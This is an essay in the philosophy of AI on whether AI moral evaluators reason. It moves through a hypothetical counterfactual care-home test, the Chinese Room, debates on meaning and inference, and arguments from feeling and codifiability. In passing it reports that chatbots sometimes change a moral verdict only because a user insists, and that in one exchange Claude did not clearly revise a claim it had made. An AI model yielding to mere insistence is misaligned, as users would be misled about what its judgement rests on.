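In a hypothetical test of this kind, testers write 40 pairs of care-home cases. The two cases in each pair differ in only one fact. The evaluator sees each case in a separate conversation and calls the manager's conduct "wrong" or "permissible".

In 20 pairs, the altered fact is morally relevant and should reverse the verdict. For example, the resident had told the manager that he never wanted to hear this kind of bad news, the manager offers to arrange a talk with his doctor instead of falsely reassuring him, or she has just learnt that the hospital's letter was about another patient with the same name. In the other 20, the altered fact is irrelevant. The letter arrives on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, the resident has a different surname, or the same sentences come in a different order.

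Evaluator A changes its verdict in 18 of the relevant pairs and 1 of the irrelevant ones. Evaluator B changes its verdict in 11 of the relevant pairs and 9 of the irrelevant ones. The table compares both evaluators with three crude procedures, assuming that five of the relevant changes remove the lie.

| Evaluator | Changes in 20 relevant pairs | Changes in 20 irrelevant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 |
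| B | 11 | 9 |
| Always answers "wrong" | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each case | about 10 | about 10 |
| Condemns every lie and nothing else | 5 | 0 |

Both rates are needed. The evaluator that always answers "wrong" never changes its verdict when irrelevant facts change, but it never changes its verdict when relevant facts change either. B changes its verdict in 55% of the relevant pairs, which might seem moderately good on its own, but it also does so in 45% of the irrelevant pairs, a difference of only 10 percentage points. A's rates are 90% for relevant pairs and 5% for irrelevant ones, a difference of 85 points.

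We can also ask how easily chance would produce these results. B changed its verdict in 20 of the 40 pairs. If relevance had nothing to do with which 20, then 11 or more of the changes would still fall among the relevant pairs about 38% of the time, so B's result is no evidence that it responds to relevant facts. A changed its verdict in 19 pairs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability that 18 or more of those changes would fall among the relevant pairs by chance is

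[C(20,18) × C(20,1) + C(20,19) × C(20,0)] / C(40,19) = 3,820 / 131,282,408,400

or about one in 34 million. Yet A and B might well agree about the original case and give equally good reasons, so someone who read only those two answers would have no grounds for preferring A.

If the one irrelevant change that affected A's verdict was from an English surname to a Nigerian one, its developers should worry about prejudice, however good the total is. The direction of each change matters too, because an evaluator that approved of the lie and condemned the honest offer to call the doctor would also count as having changed its verdict. The count also ignores facts that should make a verdict harsher or milder without reversing it. For example, the lie was already wrong, but it would look worse if the manager knew that the daughter stood to inherit.

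Testers also need more than their own opinion to decide which facts are relevant. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, faced a similar problem when they wrote pairs of short phrases in which one phrase was meant to be better by a moral or some other standard. They gave 242 pairs to five annotators who did not know what each pair was for. They kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators picked the intended phrase as better and at least four saw the intended kind of standard. A care-home test would need a similar check, preferably with annotators from more than one moral tradition.

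### Whether this is only more output

A critic can object that the forty pairs produce only eighty more verdicts, and that if one verdict cannot reveal how an evaluator works, there is little reason to think eighty can.

The reply is that varied cases can rule out rival processes, as they did with luck and the lookup table. A's 18 and 1 also rule out a fixed answer and a simple rule against lying. The idea goes back at least to Descartes. As Freire and colleagues describe, he thought a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli but could not respond fittingly across the endless variety of situations that people deal with. He took that breadth, rather than any single remark, as evidence of reason.

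Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, show how testers can rule out a specific rival explanation. They kept a dilemma and a person's demographic identity the same and varied only whether the text stated the identity or left the model to infer it. Models made more harmful decisions when they had to infer it. One innocent explanation was that the models had guessed the identity wrong. Shafiei and colleagues checked the cases where the models had inferred it correctly and found the same shift. This additional output ruled out the innocent explanation because they had chosen it to distinguish between two hypotheses.

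However, this method rules out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. A's score might come from the many discussions of truth-telling in medicine in its training data, where a patient's wish not to know usually appears alongside approval of silence. The testers could respond with stranger cases, as Haas and her colleagues recommend, or convey the wish indirectly, through an unopened letter from the hospital in the man's desk. Each success would make familiar associations a less plausible explanation, but would not rule out every other shortcut.

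Some differences between processes don't show in the verdicts, so researchers have to look for them inside the model. Liga and colleagues point out that a model's answer to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might depend on the moral content, on the fact that the sentence invites a judgement of conduct, or on the word "morally". They varied these separately, intervened on components inside 14 fairly small models, and found that largely the same components produce verdicts on thefts, rude remarks and risky shortcuts. This doesn't show that the models lack moral competence, since psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have separate mechanisms for morality. Freire and colleagues warn that finding a piece of information inside a model does not show that the model uses it properly. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* concludes that these methods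 cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations.

Suppose, finally, that an evaluator works by perfectly predicting what a panel of good medical ethicists would write. It would reverse its verdict in all 20 relevant pairs and in none of the irrelevant ones. It would use the resident's clear mind as evidence of what the ethicists would write, whereas Semler requires an agent to treat such a fact as a reason in its own right. Testing more cases could not distinguish this evaluator from one that reasons just as the ethicists do, because both would always give the same verdict. A defender of the process view must either find the difference inside the system or argue that using the fact so reliably is all that treating it as a reason requires.

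## The objection that computation is not reasoning

Every AI evaluator is a computer program, and some critics think this alone shows that it cannot reason. Cofone's remark that language models predict the most plausible continuation of a prompt is a brief version of this objection. The objection combines several arguments that need separate answers. Some critics doubt that an evaluator's words mean anything, and others doubt that it draws its verdict from its premises. Some point out that nobody can hold an evaluator to what it writes, and others base their argument on how it generates text.

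### Reason as reckoning

The view these critics oppose is older than the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. In his account, an arithmetician adds numbers, and a logician adds two names to make a statement and two statements to make an argument. He extended the idea to conduct, writing that lawyers add laws and facts to find what is right and wrong in people's actions.

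Hobbes did not explain how a physical process could also be a sensible train of thought. The computational theory of mind, which Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed in the 1960s and 1970s, offers an explanation. Logic has a simple rule that anyone who has a line of the form "If X, Y" and another line X may write down Y. Given the lines "If he is clear-minded, the decision is his" and "He is clear-minded", someone who knew no English could follow this rule by comparing shapes, and would write "The decision is his". Yet the rule never leads from true lines to a false one. Logicians have found many rules like this, and Turing showed that a simple machine can carry out any procedure made up of them. A physical system that responds only to the shapes of its symbols can therefore still draw conclusions that follow from what they mean. According to the theory, human reasoning is this kind of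 process, a computation over internal states that mean something.

A critic of this theory can deny that a computer's states mean anything, or that moving between them by such rules is inference.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes, which the people outside read as answers as good as a native speaker's. If they pass in the care-home case, he might pass out a sensible verdict with reasons, without knowing that the case concerns a lie, a cancer or even a person. Unlike Block's lookup table, the rulebook can contain any program, including one that works out answers nobody has stored.

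Searle later condensed the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A mind has thoughts that are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to make them about anything.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The Chinese room supports premise 3, because Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do and still doesn't understand Chinese. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine that does, but he denied that a program could make a machine think.

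According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the boxes. The whole system may understand Chinese although he does not, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. But this doesn't quite follow, because running the program in his head might create a second thinker there, whose knowledge of Chinese would be as hidden from him as the workings of his own brain.

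The example also understates the size of the computation. A language model with 100 billion connection strengths performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token of the care-home answer. Imagining ourselves as the clerk is a poor way to find out what such a system understands. Searle could fairly reply that adding more steps of the same kind does not explain where the meaning would come from.

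The "robot reply" tries to explain how a program's symbols could have meaning. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "door" could be connected with real doors. Searle objected that if he followed the rulebook inside the robot, the camera signals would reach him as more meaningless shapes, and he could move the robot's arms without knowing it. He also pointed out that by adding connections with the world, the reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. A defender of AI evaluators can accept this and ask which connections are needed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that even a model trained only on text has an indirect connection with cats, because cats cause people to write about cats and the writing shapes the model. Many current models also process images, so an objection based on a lack of sensory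 input does not apply to them.

### Whether an evaluator's words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Searle's. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. If they are right, the care-home answer has no literal meaning.

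Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying mammal and says this. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They also argue that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so even an unambiguous word needs a speaker who is using it in one of them. A speaker's intentions can be implicit, in the sense that her concepts guide what she says even if she could never describe how.

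Their case for the second premise begins with tokens, the pieces into which developers split text for efficiency. Tokens often fail to match units of meaning. The token for "bat" receives the same vector (a list of numbers) whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. Training adjusts the model to predict tokens, so if the model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. On this account, if the care-home answer mentions the resident's "right" to know, nothing in the evaluator settles whether the word means an entitlement or the opposite of left.

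The point about vectors is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, a token's vector starts out generic, and the network then refines it layer by layer using the surrounding words. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets a model connect "it" with "class". By the time the network computes the next token, "right" will normally have different vectors in "a right to know" and "the door on the right".

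Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that does not depend on this. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would plausibly end up with the same connection strengths as one trained on English writings. They conclude that a model's outputs are sensitive only to the statistics and not to what the sentences mean.

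This is harder to imagine than it sounds. People often write that bats fly at night because bats do fly at night, so in the other community a quite different set of facts would have to produce all the same patterns. Even if that could happen, identical states can represent different things if they have different causes. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a photograph of one identical twin, which is not a picture of the other although it resembles both. A model trained on English might similarly inherit the meanings of English words from the people who wrote the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that inheriting a meaning also requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. The disagreement is therefore again about the second premise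 and what goes on inside the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model was trained only to predict the next move, but it came to represent the board because that helped it predict. This is good evidence against the claim that a system trained on tokens can have states only about tokens.

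The probe study is weaker evidence about moral words, because the researchers could check the probe's results against the actual board, and there is no similar record of which acts are wrong. It is also unclear how wrongness could cause a human or a machine to have a concept of it, the way cats cause us to have a concept of cats. Alternatively, a word may get its meaning from its role in reasoning. "Wrong" might mean what it does because we apply it to acts such as deceiving people, and because it justifies blame and a demand for apology. An AI evaluator could use the word in this way.

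Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the view that a word gets its meaning from its pattern of use, taking "and" as their example. Someone who means "and" by the word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer A from "A and B". But an electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when two switches are on can have the same structure without meaning anything. They conclude that a pattern of use gives a word meaning only if the sentences it connects already mean something. This objection is fair against a theory that relies on structure alone, but it is weaker against one that also includes causal links to the world, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a full theory might.

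### Learning from a meaningless answer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think people should stop using language models. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one, although the ant had asserted nothing. They call meaning that readers supply in this way "ersatz meaning" and think it can be a source of knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer that mentions bats will sensibly take "bat" to refer to the animal, and may learn something true.

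The care-home manager could likewise weigh whatever argument she reads into an evaluator's answer, as the output view recommends. But if the evaluator returns only a score of 2 out of 10, she has no argument to weigh. She might accept a human adviser's verdict on trust. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model asserts nothing, its outputs are not testimony, and they leave open how people gain knowledge by relying on those outputs. A good record would be one reason to rely on a score, much as it is for a thermometer.

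Their conclusion is about outputs and would not by itself show that nothing inside an evaluator reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a comparison with someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing the language. We can doubt whether her words mean anything when she says them without doubting that she has a mind. If models lacked even implicit beliefs, they could not reason, but the Othello result makes the general claim that they lack such beliefs difficult to defend.

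### Inference and association

Even if an evaluator has meaningful states, it might only associate them. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) describes a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and always goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. Someone who wakes, remembers that it rained heavily all night, and concludes that the streets are full of puddles has made an inference.

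Boghossian thinks the depressive fails to infer because he does not take his thought about fun to support his thought about suffering. Under this requirement, called the taking condition, a thinker who infers a conclusion from a premise must take the premise to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Rain is evidence of puddles and fun is not evidence of suffering, but Boghossian rejects this difference in the quality of the connection as the explanation because bad reasoning is still reasoning.

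Boghossian's main argument is about responsibility. We criticise people for reasoning badly, but not for thoughts that just occur to them, or for seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion. The visual system is wired to produce the illusion, and anything could be wired in this way. We could even imagine a creature that went straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Boghossian would not call that an inference, because the creature would not have seen how the axioms support the theorem.

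He was writing about people, but a critic can apply the condition to an AI evaluator. The network's fixed connection strengths take the evaluator from "clear-minded" and "told him there was nothing to worry about" to "wrong". The critic says that nothing in the network approves this step, so the evaluator doesn't infer its verdict, just as the eye doesn't infer that the lines are unequal.

The evaluator writes "so" and "because", and if asked, it will explain how the man's clear mind supports the verdict. A critic will answer that this explanation is only more text. But Boghossian does not require a reasoner to take its premises to support its conclusion explicitly, or to feel anything when it does. He compares this to following the rules for using a phone, which a new owner does deliberately at first and later without thinking. A state that guides the evaluator from premise to verdict, and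 that it can make explicit on request, might be similar enough to count. Researchers would have to look at what produces a given evaluator's verdicts to decide whether it has such a state.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

An obvious way to meet the taking condition would be to add another premise. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue that shows why this fails. Achilles tries to make a Tortoise accept the conclusion of a simple argument about a triangle. The same thing can happen with the care-home case:

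- (A) A clear-minded person should decide for himself whether to hear his diagnosis.
- (B) The resident is clear-minded.
- (Z) The resident should decide for himself whether to hear his diagnosis.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z is true. The Tortoise agrees and writes C down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles must then ask him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true then Z is true. The Tortoise will accept D too, and every further statement Achilles adds, without ever drawing the conclusion.

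A reasoner must at some point simply move from premises to conclusion. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) use the regress against Boghossian's condition that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. If taking A and B to support Z were a further premise, the thinker would have to take the enlarged set of premises to support Z, and so on, and nobody could draw any conclusion without infinitely many premises. Boghossian recognizes this danger and doesn't treat taking as a premise, but he hasn't fully explained what it is or how it leads the thinker to the conclusion.

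The regress also weakens the complaint that a computer's steps are wired in. A program that stored the rule "from 'If X, Y' and X, write Y" only as another line of text would be stuck like the Tortoise. To write Y, it needs a mechanism that carries out the rule, and people presumably need one too. So the fact that a system takes some steps without first consulting a reason for them doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

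### Inference without taking

McHugh and Way reject the taking condition for humans as well as machines. Small children and animals seem to reason, but they probably lack the concept of support, which a thinker needs in order to believe that one thing supports another. That belief would also have to be rational for the inference to be rational, and it is hard to see how it could become rational without an earlier inference. McHugh and Way accept only that a reasoner treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, which she can do without thinking about support. For example, someone who reasons that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, that they aren't in her jacket, and so that they are in her bag would be irrational if she also denied that the premises support the conclusion.

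In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies adds some everyday cases. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" Someone goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing that she will. Smithies thinks both have drawn an inference, although neither has considered whether their evidence supports their conclusion.

Smithies also argues that taking does not explain the difference between inference and association. Suppose the depressive does believe that his having fun supports the claim that the world is full of suffering. If this belief and the thought that he is having fun together triggered the conviction that he is the King of Spain, that would be association. If they triggered the thought about suffering in the same way, that would also be association, even though he took his having fun to support it. For inference,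 the beliefs have to cause the conclusion in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what the right way is.

This removes one argument against the view that AI evaluators reason, but it doesn't show that they do. McHugh and Way, like Smithies, are discussing inferences that a person makes, not processes in a part of her, such as her visual system. Smithies suggests that a state may belong to the person only if she can bring its content to consciousness. It is unclear how to draw that line in a language model. We could count information as the evaluator's own if the evaluator can report it and use it for many purposes, a criterion that resembles access consciousness. Information that affects only one narrow step would then belong to a part of the system.

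Inference and association should also differ in what happens when a thought loses its support. If a friend convinces the depressive that his having fun has nothing to do with suffering, he will probably still have the gloomy thought. But if the person who inferred puddles from rain learns that she dreamt the rain, she will drop the conclusion or look for other evidence. An evaluator would be more like the depressive if it accepted that the manager told the resident the truth but still condemned her for deceiving him.

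### Being held to what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom regards a reason as a move in a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he argues that someone who asserts a claim undertakes a commitment. Other people may then point out what follows from the claim, ask for grounds, and object if it conflicts with something else she has said. If she can't answer, she loses her entitlement to the claim and should withdraw it. What she is committed to also depends on her other claims. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* explains that a speaker who says "it's red" is committed to saying the fruit is ripe if she has also called it a raspberry, but to saying it is not ripe if she has called it a blackberry.

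The objection is that AI evaluators produce sentences that look like reasons but do not give reasons, because they undertake no commitments. Muhammad tested this in a single exchange with the model Claude Sonnet in November 2025. When asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, Claude said that these products can give lonely people genuine comfort and recommended regulation instead. When Muhammad asked it to reconsider in terms of manipulation and the commodification of intimacy, it expressed more concern but kept its conclusion. Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that the products made users more withdrawn and harmed their mental health. Claude acknowledged the conflict and said that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said in its own voice that its earlier claim about comfort was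 false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a reasoner should revise its commitments without clearly revising its own.

As Muhammad concedes, one exchange is little evidence, and it can also be read another way. A careful person who is asked to suppose that studies have refuted her claim doesn't have to withdraw it, and might well say that her view would change if the studies were real. A better test would resemble the forty pairs of care-home cases, but within a single conversation. The evaluator should reconsider its verdict if the daughter adds that her father once asked never to hear bad news, and stand by it if she only repeats that she knows best. If it gives way in both cases, it was not committed to its verdict.

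Even an evaluator that passes this test may be hard to hold to its judgements for long. Goldstein and Levinstein note that current agents typically start each session without any memory of earlier ones, and that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. The manager could get one verdict on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, from a system with no record of the first. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One response they consider treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. An evaluator could then keep its commitments for the length of a conversation, which is a short time for someone relying on them.

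On Brandom's account, commitments depend partly on how people treat one another, so the same program might undertake commitments in one society and not in another. If he is right, today's evaluators may not give reasons in the full sense, but the explanation would be their lack of memory and the way people treat them, rather than the fact that they compute. Examining their circuits would not reveal this explanation. Developers can address the lack of memory by giving a program a permanent record of its verdicts and requiring it to explain any departure from them.

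### A stochastic core

The argument closest to Cofone's remark concerns how language models generate text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) focuses on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it has rained. A more careful reasoner compares several explanations, including a sprinkler, and picks the best. Chatbots often seem to do the same. When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then choose the battery.

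Floridi and colleagues think that language models are "stochastic", or governed by chance, at the core and abductive only on the surface. A model draws its words from probabilities, and its answers look like explanations because people wrote the training data and often explained things in it. It does not check its explanations against the world or detect when it lacks an answer. They say a model tends towards "over-abduction", meaning that it offers an explanation where a person would say she needed more information.

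Chance matters less than the label suggests. Suppose that when the care-home answer reaches its verdict, the network assigns a probability of 97% to "wrong" and 3% to "permissible". If the system draws at random from these probabilities, it will approve of the manager about 3 times in 100, which is a good reason to worry about reliability. But developers can remove the randomness by having the system always choose the most probable token, as Floridi and colleagues mention. The verdict comes to depend on the facts of the case earlier, when the network computes the 97%, and calling the final step a draw from probabilities does not describe that computation.

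Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to predict them. Developers also train models for other purposes afterwards. More importantly, the task that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring people who left descendants, but human brains can also do algebra.

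Goldstein and Levinstein report a case in which researchers could see the difference between remembering answers and calculating them. The researchers trained a network on clock addition, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first it memorised the examples, so it was perfect on sums it had seen and poor on others. With further training it developed a general method, which in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds by going round it, and then it lost the memorised answers. Its task was the same throughout, so someone who knew only that it had been trained to predict the right answer couldn't have told whether it was remembering or adding.

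Floridi and colleagues accept that models recombine what they have learnt in new ways, but they call this statistical inference and compare a successful model to a student who has seen many worked solutions. This comparison can be tested. Millière and Buckner describe a careful sceptic who thinks that models succeed on cases similar to their training examples and fail on cases that are truly different. There is some evidence for this, since small changes in the wording of a task have sometimes made performance collapse. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention research suggesting that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. An evaluator might judge lies with a similar collection of narrow rules.

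### What "merely" leaves out

People who say that a language model merely predicts words, or merely computes, imply that nothing more interesting is also true of it. A low-level description cannot show this. A pocket calculator moves electric charges, and it also adds. When a medical ethicist considers the care-home case, charged atoms pass through the walls of her nerve cells and chemicals cross the gaps between them. A critic could say that this is all that happens. We don't accept that as proof that she isn't reasoning, because the description of her nerve cells and the
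 statement that she is reasoning can both be true.

Brains may well compute too, as many cognitive scientists think, and many also think that prediction is a large part of what brains do. If so, computation and prediction are compatible with reasoning; if not, the critic should be able to explain what brains do instead and why reasoning depends on it. Searle thought that understanding comes from the biology of the brain, as digestion comes from the biology of the stomach, and he pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But he did not identify the biological property that matters, and some simulations are instances of what they simulate. For example, a computer that simulates a game of chess has played one. Reasoning may be like chess in this respect, as it is on the theory that descends from Hobbes.

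This does not show that every computation is reasoning, since a microwave oven's timer computes but doesn't reason. Defenders of AI evaluators therefore have to show that a particular system performs the right kind of computation. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Millière and Buckner say that informed researchers disagree about the same systems largely because they start from different, often unstated, theories of meaning and thought. They recommend controlled experiments and study of the mechanisms inside trained models, because researchers cannot tell what a model has learnt to do from a description of its training task.

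### Proofs that a computer can check

Floridi and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that a language model "proves nothing" and that such models are not reliably accurate at complex mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and computers have checked every step of many of the proofs.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier lines, definitions or axioms by one of a small number of rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, notes that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and concludes that the sum is even because it is twice a whole number. The checker confirms that the definition of "even" permits the first and last steps and that a law of arithmetic permits the second. If any step fails, it rejects the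 proof. It applies the same rules whether a person or a program wrote the proof.

These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only reproduce familiar patterns of explanation, because nobody had written the proofs before. A single wrong step can also invalidate a proof. If a system got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing a 1,000-step proof without a mistake would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. A system that regularly succeeds must either be far more accurate than that or find and correct its own errors, and we expect both of a good reasoner.

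Machine-checked proofs by AI systems don't settle the philosophical dispute. Searle could say the system that wrote the proof is another Chinese Room, and Boghossian could ask whether it took each line to support the next. The checker applies the rules of logic perfectly, yet few people would say it understands numbers. Floridi and colleagues might add that the model only proposes a proof and the checker supplies the justification, which would fit their view that models are good at generating hypotheses but need something else to test them. But that doesn't explain how the model finds a correct chain of a thousand steps among the vast number of incorrect ones.

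No similar checker exists for moral verdicts. A computer can confirm that Z follows from A and B in the Tortoise's argument about the resident, but the difficult questions are whether A is true and whether this man is clear-minded enough for it to apply to him. Mathematicians can begin from exact definitions and axioms that nearly all of them accept, whereas moral philosophers have no agreed axioms, and words such as "harm", "deceive" and "clear-minded" have no definitions precise enough for a machine to apply without judgement.

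Adding a fact can also overturn a moral conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a conclusion that follows from A and B still follows from A, B and anything else. If we learn that the resident once asked never to hear bad news, we may no longer think the manager had to offer him the diagnosis. We could rewrite A to say that a clear-minded person should decide for himself unless he has already asked not to know. We would then need another exception for a man who made that request years ago under a misunderstanding, and another for news that would put his grandchildren at risk if he never heard it. Nobody has a complete list of such exceptions. A person weighing the case recognises them as they come up, but a checker could confirm only that the verdict follows from the exceptions someone had written down.

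A mathematician with a checked proof can rely on the theorem without knowing anything about the system that found it, but the care-home manager can't rely on a moral verdict in that way. To check it thoroughly, she would have to judge for herself whether the evaluator noticed the right facts and weighed them correctly, which is the judgement she wanted help with.

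## The objection that nothing moral is going on

A tax program can work out that a payment breaks the law without making a moral judgement about it. Some critics think an AI evaluator does no more than this when it calls the care-home manager's lie wrong. They may grant that it understands the words and infers its verdict from the facts, but they deny that the verdict is a moral judgement. They think the evaluator lacks something that human judges have, though they disagree about what it is.

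### Feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea of a philosophical zombie to morality. Her zombies give to charity, betray their friends and respect or violate people's rights just as we do, but without sympathy or guilt. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in this respect. In outline, her argument is:

1. Something that feels nothing cannot value anything.
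2. Something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. So nothing without feeling is a moral agent.

A robot might see a woman struggling with her shopping and offer to carry it. Véliz says that the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve her arms and no idea how aching arms feel. Its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights. When people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it would cause, and the memory of their own pain may make them flinch. Véliz thinks they must have felt some pain, though not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour.

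Semler holds that we think about other people's pain with a third-person concept, which a being without feelings could share. Semler uses two further cases to question whether having a little feeling makes the difference. Someone who has known only ordinary sadness can't claim on that basis to understand severe depression, and a depressed friend might resent the claim. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we understand why it is wrong to hurt one. But the people in these cases, like those in Semler's examples of beliefs and desires, have feelings of their own. They may well think about the octopus by supposing that something is bad for it in roughly the way pain is bad for them.

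Véliz also follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without passions. Semler replies that desires can move an agent without being felt. Semler adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasant feelings, since we sometimes do things because they are right. This second reply doesn't really answer Véliz's argument. If a carer flinches at the thought of deceiving the resident, that feeling can move her even though her aim is to treat him honestly rather than to avoid the flinch.

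Most of Véliz's argument is about agents we could hold accountable, and an evaluator need not be one. But she also claims that an agent without feeling cannot identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. If current evaluators feel nothing, the care-home answer is some evidence against this claim. Véliz also wrote that we can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. That fairly described the software that selected job candidates in 2021. Users can now change a chatbot's verdict by giving it a reason, though sometimes they only need to insist.

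*Moral zombies* is about motives as much as understanding, whereas the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Semler discusses, made a claim about understanding alone. He holds that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without a firm grasp of when certain emotions are justified. He compares this concept to "red". A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she could not grasp why some colours make people feel calm or happy, because that depends on how the colours look. An evaluator might similarly know that deceived patients feel betrayed without grasping what this feeling has to do with wrongness.

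Semler thinks this sets the bar too high, because the blind woman has the concept "red" even if she cannot draw a few of the inferences, and she may be able to draw even those. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might guess that red goes with anger because of its association with fire and blood. Semler also points out that a philosophical zombie would use the word "wrong" exactly as we do. This reply is weaker, since Rodogno could say that the zombie uses the word without having the concept.

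A person can know when an emotion is justified without feeling it. A judge who feels nothing after thirty years of sentencing burglars still knows when a victim's anger is reasonable. Rodogno could answer that she learnt this when she was younger and did feel things, since he holds that emotions are necessary for acquiring the concept. Semler replies that examples or definitions might be enough without them. A language model has learnt from a huge number of examples, nearly all written by people who had the emotions. It is hard to say whether it has acquired the concept this way, but the absence of a feeling when it judges does not show that it hasn't.

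*The heart of an AI* makes the more modest claim that AI cannot currently make appropriate moral judgements because it lacks emotions such as sympathy. If an appropriate judgement is just one that suits the case, ordinary testing can settle whether AI can make such judgements.

### Judgement that no rules capture

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection, in an argument against autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, sets it out roughly as follows:

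1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser based the second premise on the work of philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The growing list of exceptions to the principle about clear-minded patients illustrates his point. Jonathan Dancy goes further, denying that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. Purves and his colleagues did not commit themselves on what judgement requires instead, but they mentioned consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust one's principles and views of particular cases until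 they fit together. They thought a programmed robot could have none of these.

They said little in defence of the first premise, because it seemed obvious that programmers give robots step-by-step instructions. The premise does not fit a language model, since nobody wrote the evaluator a rule about lying to patients. *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) makes the same point about driverless cars, whose developers train the system on a very large set of examples instead of listing the circumstances in which a car may hit someone. Danaher had already suggested that machine learning might avoid the problem, and Semler says that the codifiability problem comes from how people program machines, not from the machines' lack of consciousness.

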